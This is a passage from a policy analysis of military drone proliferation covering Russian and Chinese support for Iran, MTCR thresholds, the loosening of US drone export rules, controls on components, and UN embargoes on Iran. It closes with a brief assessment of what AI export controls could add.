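When Israel and then the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, Russia and China condemned the attacks but did not intervene. Putin said that Russia's partnership treaty with Iran had no articles on defence. Both governments did more in 2026 but still did not fight. Russia and China reportedly gave Iran satellite images, including some that helped it destroy an American E-3 radar aircraft in March, and Russia reportedly advised it on using drones. Zelenskyy accused Russia of also sending Iran Russian-made Shahed drones.

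The satellite images were valuable because an image less than a day old can show whether an aircraft is still parked where a planner expects it. The advice was also useful because Russia had by then launched many more Shaheds than Iran had. The images and advice let Iran hit back harder, but they did not stop any American or Israeli raids.

Under a treaty signed in June 2024, Russia and North Korea must each give military help if a third state attacks the other. North Korea had supplied Russia with huge numbers of shells, and later that year it sent thousands of soldiers to fight Ukraine. Iran had less to bargain with because Russia could already make Shahed drones itself, which may be why Russia did not make Iran the same promise.

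This is only part of the explanation. Fighting the United States and Israel for Iran would have been far more dangerous for Russia than anything North Korea was likely to ask of it, and Russia's army was busy in Ukraine. Russia also gained from the war without fighting in it, because oil prices rose and Gulf states used up Patriots that Ukraine needed. Iran itself has been wary of formal alliances since its revolution, whose slogan was "neither East nor West".

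Drones sped up Iran's alignment with Russia. The two had fought on the same side in Syria since 2015, but until 2022 Russia was the stronger partner and rarely needed Iranian weapons. Russia's purchase of Shaheds gave the two armed forces a shared weapon and a reason to exchange what they learned, which probably contributed to the help given in 2026. Drones were also part of Iran's relationship with China, but that relationship was built on oil.

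Iran comes closest to using drones as a substitute for a protector. Drones helped it keep fighting when nobody came to its aid, but they did not stop Israel and the United States from attacking it twice. Saudi Arabia, which has American bases and now two formal allies, has also suffered drone attacks, but no state has tried to bomb its leaders.

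## Whether export controls work

In the 2026 war, Iran used drones that contained American-designed chips, which the United States has barred from sale to Iran since the 1990s. The sixth premise is that export controls cannot stop middle powers from getting or selling cheap drones.

An export control can keep a state from ever getting a weapon. If it doesn't, it can still delay the weapon's arrival, or make the state pay more or accept a worse weapon. It can also change who supplies the weapon, which may hurt the government that imposed the control. Even a short delay can decide a war. Azerbaijan ordered its TB2s in June 2020 and attacked that September, so a year's delay would have kept them out of the fighting in Nagorno-Karabakh.

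### How the Missile Technology Control Regime works

Seven industrial countries announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) on 16 April 1987. It now has 35 members, including Turkey but not Iran, Israel or China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), China agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines without joining. The regime is not a treaty. Each government applies the guidelines through its own laws, and members that ignore them face no penalty under the regime.

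The founders of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) wanted to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and later guidelines added chemical and biological weapons. They included drones, which can carry a warhead much as a cruise missile does, but left out crewed aircraft. An official reviewing an application to export a drone applies the MTCR guidelines roughly as follows.

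1. *Can the drone carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km?* If so, it belongs to Category I, and the official starts from a "strong presumption to deny" the sale, whatever the buyer's purpose. The government may approve such sales only on "rare occasions", after the buyer's government has made binding promises about use and resale. It may not approve the export of a factory for Category I drones at all.
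2. *If not, can it fly at least 300 km with any payload?* Then it belongs to Category II. The official decides case by case, considering for example whether the drone could help a weapons programme or reach terrorists.
3. *Does the buyer intend to use it to deliver weapons of mass destruction?* If the evidence points that way, the presumption of denial applies to both categories.

The Missile Technology Control Regime does not cover most drones that cannot fly 300 km, such as FPV drones. In every case, the exporting government makes the final decision on whether to allow the export.

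CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* (2025), by the missile specialist Tom Karako, traces the two thresholds to a Pentagon working group of 1983. An American nuclear weapons laboratory had estimated that the lightest nuclear warhead a new nuclear state could build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg. The group chose 300 km because that was about the shortest useful range on the Korean peninsula, the smallest region it was worried about. It was thinking of missiles that could miss by up to 10 km, which are of little use without a nuclear warhead. A Shahed is accurate enough to do damage with a small conventional one. The thresholds therefore identify drones that could carry an early atomic bomb, and they are a poor guide to which drones help a middle power coerce its neighbours.

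The table applies the thresholds to four drones. Range here means how far the aircraft could fly one way on a full tank, regardless of how far its radio link reaches. *TB2 Bayraktar* (Péria-Peigné, 2023) gives the TB2's cruising speed as 130 km/h, so an 18-hour flight covers about 2,300 km.

| Drone | Payload | One-way range | Category | Guideline for exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayraktar TB2 | 150 kg | About 2,300 km | II | Case by case |
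| Shahed-136 | 40–90 kg | 1,000–2,500 km | II | Case by case |
| MQ-9 Reaper | About 1,700 kg | About 1,850 km | I | Presumption of denial |
| Akıncı | 1,500 kg | Well over 300 km | I | Presumption of denial |

The strictest rule therefore does not cover the TB2 or the Shahed, the best-known drones of Turkey and Iran. A member that sells TB2s must consider each sale but can approve all of them without breaking the guidelines. Iran is not a member, so the guidelines do not limit its sales of Shaheds.

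The Akıncı carries three times the Category I payload threshold, and the guidelines say exports in that category should be rare. Turkey is a member, yet Baykar reports Akıncı contracts with 16 countries. The Saudi contract is harder to reconcile with the guidelines, because it allows up to 70% of production in Saudi Arabia and they rule out any transfer of Category I production facilities. Turkey could argue that assembly lines do not count as production facilities, or that a reusable aircraft does not belong on a missile list. Members discuss sales privately, so it is unclear whether any of them objected.

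Turkey also belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses, but its members too decide for themselves what to export. Coşkun (2022), in *Strengthening Turkish Policy on Drone Exports*, notes that no international framework deals specifically with drone sales. He urged Turkey to publish its sales and the principles behind them, but thought it unrealistic to expect Turkey to limit sales if doing so would put it at a disadvantage against other sellers.

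The regime has done better against ballistic missiles than against drones. Karako credits it with slowing missile programmes, raising their cost, and helping to stop or reverse some, in countries from Iraq to Brazil. It could do this because the United States and its allies made most of the technology. By the time many governments wanted armed drones, they could also buy them from China.

### Whether American refusals created competitors

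Many American analysts think the regime has been harmful as well as ineffective. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an American air-power research group, wrote that the limits were "driving America's security partners into the arms of China".

The best evidence comes from *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), a study of which countries obtained armed drones between 1994 and 2019. It found that a country's type of government made no significant difference until 2010. From 2011 non-democracies became more likely to get armed drones, which the study attributes to China's entry into the market. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, an earlier Majalla article based on the same research, reports that only three countries had armed drones before 2011 and another 18 obtained them by 2019. Of those 18, 11 bought from China, while the United States sold armed drones only to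 France in those years.

Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Egypt and Iraq, all American partners, bought Chinese drones, according to Dent and Rumley's *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* (2025). Washington had repeatedly refused the region's requests for drones. International transfers of military drones of all kinds rose from 736 in 2001–2010 to 1,734 in 2011–2020, according to CSIS's *Rising Demand and Proliferating Supply of Military UAS*.

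The American refusals therefore changed who supplied the drones and prevented few purchases. But the United States might not have made the sales even without the MTCR. Nine of China's 11 customers were non-democracies when they first bought, and Washington has other reasons to turn such governments down. Its 2015 export policy, for example, required buyers to obey human rights law and not to use drones for unlawful force against their own people. Some governments may have chosen China to avoid such conditions.

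The Hoover Institution describes Turkey's drone programme as essentially born of frustration. Turkey bought six unarmed drones from an American company in 1996 and ordered ten more from Israel in 2006, which took five years to arrive. According to The Intercept's *The Second Drone Age* (2019), Washington would not sell Turkey armed drones because it was concerned that the country could become a security problem for Israel.

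The dates only partly support this account. RealClearWorld's *Turkey and the Narrative Around Drones* (2021) says Turkey began trying to build a drone almost immediately after buying the American ones, but made this a priority only after it failed to get armed American drones. Selçuk Bayraktar demonstrated a homemade drone to Turkish officials in 2005, and Baykar began to develop the TB2 in 2009, according to TRENDS's *Turkey's Path to Drone Power*. Péria-Peigné traces Turkey's drones to the three-year arms embargo that the United States imposed after Turkey occupied northern Cyprus in 1974, which led Turkey to set out to make its own weapons. This explanation also begins with an American refusal to supply arms, though an earlier and broader one.

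Washington's refusals to sell Turkey armed drones probably mattered most by changing what the Turkish military wanted. In 2005 many officials in Ankara still preferred buying American and Israeli drones to developing their own. If the United States had sold them armed Predators, an older relative of the Reaper, Baykar might have remained a small supplier of unarmed aircraft. The refusals also delayed Turkey for several years. Daily Sabah dates the TB2's first firing tests to December 2015, long after Turkey first wanted armed drones. The delay might have lasted longer if Washington's allies had also refused to supply Turkey. According to Protothema's *Revealed*, a British-based manufacturer supplied a crucial missile component while the Turkish drone was in development.

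Price explains Turkey's exports better than American refusals do. The TB2 costs about a quarter as much as a Reaper. It is also below the Category I threshold, so American companies could have sold something similar without a presumption of denial. In 2020 Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, quoted in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball 2020), predicted that looser rules would not help the United States win markets that China and Israel dominated, because demand was shifting to smaller drones. Many of the countries that have since bought their first armed drones from Turkey, such as Niger, could not have afforded Reapers. American refusals mattered more to the Gulf monarchies, which could have afforded them.

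Karako blames the MTCR for too much when he writes that its restrictions are why Ukraine had Turkish drones and not American ones in February 2022. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, cites a Reuters report that Washington withheld large drones from Kyiv because it feared that Russia might capture the technology, a concern that would have applied without the MTCR.

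### How Washington loosened its rules

Starting in 2017, the United States asked the other members to relax the guidelines for some drones, then changed its own interpretation without waiting for them to agree.

| Date | What changed | What stayed restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2020 | Officials could treat some Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II | Faster drones; cruise missiles |
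| January 2025 | Officials gained more freedom to approve Category I exports, including missiles, to certain partners | Presumption of denial remained; no transfer of factories |
| 15 September 2025 | The State Department began to review drone exports as it reviews fighter jets | Missiles |
| 20 January 2026 | Civilian drones that fly for 30 minutes to an hour no longer needed a licence for most Wassenaar members; some longer-range ones could go to close allies without an individual licence | Drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km |
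| 13 August 2026 | Civilian drones that fly for less than three hours no longer needed a licence for most countries | Drones with a range of 300 km or more; some cameras, lasers and navigation equipment |

In July 2020, the United States moved export applications for drones such as the Reaper and the Global Hawk from a policy of denial to case-by-case review. *UAV Policy Update*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports with civilian uses, explains the change. The U.S. government justified it in a January 2021 rule, arguing that a rigid presumption of denial put members' companies at a disadvantage against sellers outside the regime. Christopher Ford, then a State Department official, argued in New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* that many of these aircraft posed no threat of delivering nuclear weapons.

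Speed was an awkward test because the Shahed is a weapon that flies far slower than 800 km/h. Critics were more worried about the precedent. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in 2018 that members might later use the same reasoning to relax the rules for ballistic missiles with conventional warheads. Turkey exported the Akıncı after the American change, so it could cite the American example, though it had strong commercial reasons to sell anyway.

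The September 2025 policy went further by dropping the speed test. The United States can now sell drones on much the same terms as F-16s, which it exports widely but with conditions. Stone and Catchpole (2025), in *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports*, report that the policy cleared the way for Saudi Arabia's request for more than 100 Reapers. An American official said the aim was to stop "ceding that space to Turkey and China".

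Political willingness to sell may matter more than the rule. The UAE won US approval for armed drones in 2020 after failing to get them earlier. Washington approved the sale of eight Reaper-type drones to Qatar in March 2025, six months before the September policy. Iran's success against Reapers in 2026 may limit future sales more than the MTCR.

The two Commerce Department rules affect smaller civilian aircraft. In the January rule, *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security expected the change to reduce licence applications by only 30 a year. Fenwick's *BIS Eases Export Control Requirements for Certain Commercial Drones* (2026) lists Canada, Germany, Japan and Mexico among the countries that no longer needed a licence for the affected drones.

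The August rule covered far more. Under the old 30-minute limit on flight time, most commercial drones required a licence for many destinations, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026). The bureau raised the limit to three hours and dropped a test of how well a drone flies in strong wind. Armies in Ukraine have adapted many commercial drones for combat, so the change has some military significance. But buyers could already get similar drones from other countries, which was one of the bureau's reasons for relaxing the rule. Drones like the TB2 and the Shahed-136 can fly for more than three hours and would not qualify.

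The bureau kept tighter controls on drones with certain thermal cameras, lasers and navigation equipment, however short their flights, because it was concerned that an adversary could buy a cheap drone and remove an expensive sensor. Controlling drones by their sensors is sensible, since good sensors come from fewer suppliers than airframes do.

On the same day, the United States moved to restrict drone imports. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026) describes a 100% tariff on drones above 25 kg from 3 September, with lower rates for the European Union, Britain, Japan and a few others, but not Turkey. Companies can get temporary relief if they build factories in the United States. Militarnyi's *Washington Offers Baykar to Localize Drone Production in the US* reports that, according to Turkey's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, Washington has asked the Turkish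 company Baykar to do this, having once refused to supply Turkey with armed drones.

### Cameras, engines and chips

A government that sells no drones can still refuse to sell parts for them. In October 2020, Canada stopped exporting the camera used on Turkey's TB2 drone, one of the clearest cases of an export control having a visible effect. The Turkish company Aselsan had a replacement in service by the end of 2021, but Péria-Peigné reports that it performed less well than the Canadian camera and that foreign customers preferred to buy a camera separately.

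The halt therefore temporarily lowered the quality of the drone Baykar could offer and made extra work for its customers. But it did not stop production, and it gave Aselsan a market it would not otherwise have had. By the time Canada eased its restrictions, Turkey no longer depended on the Canadian camera.

American restrictions had a similar effect on Turkish suppliers. After Turkey's incursion into northern Syria in 2019, Congress imposed what Brookings calls a "shadow embargo". Turkish companies responded by replacing American parts with their own, with mixed results. Turkish leaders also blame American restrictions for a fall in attack-helicopter exports and for hindering sales of the TB2. They have an interest in blaming Washington, but foreign parts give the supplier's government a say in where the finished weapon can be exported.

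Engines are harder to control because civilians use the same ones. The Austrian company Rotax makes piston engines for light aircraft, and both the TB2 and Iran's Mohajer-6 have used them. Its Canadian owner, BRP, said in October 2020 that it would stop supplying countries where the use of its engines was unclear. Turkey was already developing its own engine, the PD170, which powers the Anka and Baykar's newer TB3. Iran relied on smuggling. In 2022 Ukrainian forces recovered a Mohajer-6 with a Rotax engine from the Black Sea. BRP said it had not authorised any sale to Iran and started an investigation.

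Flying clubs and private owners in many countries buy Austrian Rotax engines, so smugglers have many possible sources. The Shahed-136 instead uses an Iranian-made copy of a small German engine, the Limbach L550. Stopping all smuggling of Rotax engines would therefore hurt Iran's surveillance drones but not its one-way drones.

The Shahed's electronics are mostly foreign. Ukrainian investigators who took one apart in 2022 identified 52 components, of which 40 appeared to come from 13 American companies. These findings do not show that those companies sold to Iran, because a chip carries its designer's name even if it has passed through several distributors in several countries. Many of these parts are also used in cars and household appliances, so factories make them in enormous numbers.

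In CSIS's discussion *MTCR Reform* (2025), Karako called it hubris to think that any country could keep such parts out of enemy drones altogether. Raising the price is a more realistic goal, but the controls' effect on price is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same drone programme without them. The best price record comes from Russia, whose cost per Shahed appears to have fallen by almost two-thirds after it moved from buying the drones to building them, even as Western governments tightened controls on chips for Russia. The price might have fallen further without the controls, but Russia saved more by making the drones itself in large numbers than it lost through the controls.

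Even successful controls on chips may not change much. Suppose the restricted electronics in a $35,000 Shahed normally cost $5,000, and smugglers charge three times as much. The drone then costs $45,000. If one in ten gets through, the cost per target rises from $350,000 to $450,000. That is less than half of the roughly $1 million Russia spends per target with its most cost-effective missile.

Export controls may have limited the quality of drones more than their number. Sanctions are a plausible reason why Iran's surveillance drones lag behind Turkey's, since few companies make good sensors and turboprops. But sanctions cannot be the only reason, because Saudi Arabia has access to foreign parts and has also struggled to build large drones of its own.

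### United Nations restrictions on Iran

The United Nations has restricted Iran's arms trade for most of the past two decades. A 2007 Security Council resolution banned Iran from exporting weapons, and a 2010 resolution banned states from selling it major arms such as combat aircraft. The 2015 nuclear agreement led to Resolution 2231, which replaced both bans with a requirement for Council approval. That requirement was due to expire after five years for conventional arms and after eight for missile technology.

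In August 2020 the United States asked the UN Security Council to extend the arms restrictions on Iran. Only the Dominican Republic voted with it. Russia and China voted against, and the other 11 members abstained. The restrictions ended on 18 October.

Iran armed the Houthis and Hezbollah despite the UN arms embargo, which ended in October 2020. The embargo may have done more to deter governments, which have more to lose from openly breaching a UN resolution. Iran exported drones mostly to armed groups while the embargo was in force, and its best-known sales to governments, Ethiopia and Russia, came afterwards. The end of the embargo may not explain this shift, because Turkey's victories with the TB2 in 2020 also increased demand for drones. For customers unwilling to defy the Security Council, the embargo removed a cheap competitor to Turkey and China.

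Resolution 2231's missile restrictions lasted until October 2023 and covered the MTCR's list of equipment, which includes drones that can fly 300 km, such as the Shahed-136. Britain, France and the United States therefore argued that Iran's deliveries to Russia in 2022 broke the resolution. Iran and Russia rejected this, and Russia, the buyer, could veto any response by the Security Council.

Britain, France and Germany began restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, accusing it of breaking the nuclear agreement. The sanctions, including the arms embargo, returned a month later. Russia and China, both permanent members of the Security Council, declared the move invalid, and Chinese firms remain a major source of parts for Iranian drones. The embargo gives other governments legal grounds to seize shipments and prosecute middlemen, which probably makes Iran's purchases slower and more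 expensive. But it cannot cut off Iran's supplies while Russia and China reject it. Its effect on Iran's exports is harder to judge, because Iran has been at war for most of 2026 and has needed its own drones.

### What controls on AI could add

The best-known export controls on AI, which the United States introduced in 2022, restrict sales of the most powerful processors. These processors train large AI models in data centres and use far too much power for a small drone. The Jetson that Ukrainian intelligence found in an Iranian-made Shahed is a small computer board that students and robot makers buy. American law already banned its sale to Iran, so a new rule would add little unless governments also did more to trace distributors.

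That tracing might be worthwhile for large orders. Smuggling ten Jetsons for a test is easy, but equipping 10,000 Shaheds would require orders large enough for a distributor to notice. Iran could respond by fitting the computers to only a few drones, or by using Chinese boards that do the same work less well. Either choice would slow the spread of terminal guidance but would not affect the basic Shahed, which doesn't use it.

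Training the software is not much of an obstacle either. A model that recognises trucks or tanks is tiny compared with those behind chatbots, and a few ordinary graphics cards are enough to train one. Many vision models are also free to download. Controls on data-centre chips might do more to limit the software armies use on the ground to analyse large amounts of video and intercepted radio traffic, though a middle power could rent computing power abroad.

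The combat footage that improves such models is scarcer. Ukraine could refuse to share its footage and trained models, or share them only with partners that agree not to pass them on. This resembles the early years of the MTCR, when a small group of states controlled most of the technology, but copying a file is much easier than smuggling a rocket engine. Russia also has footage, which it could pass to Iran.
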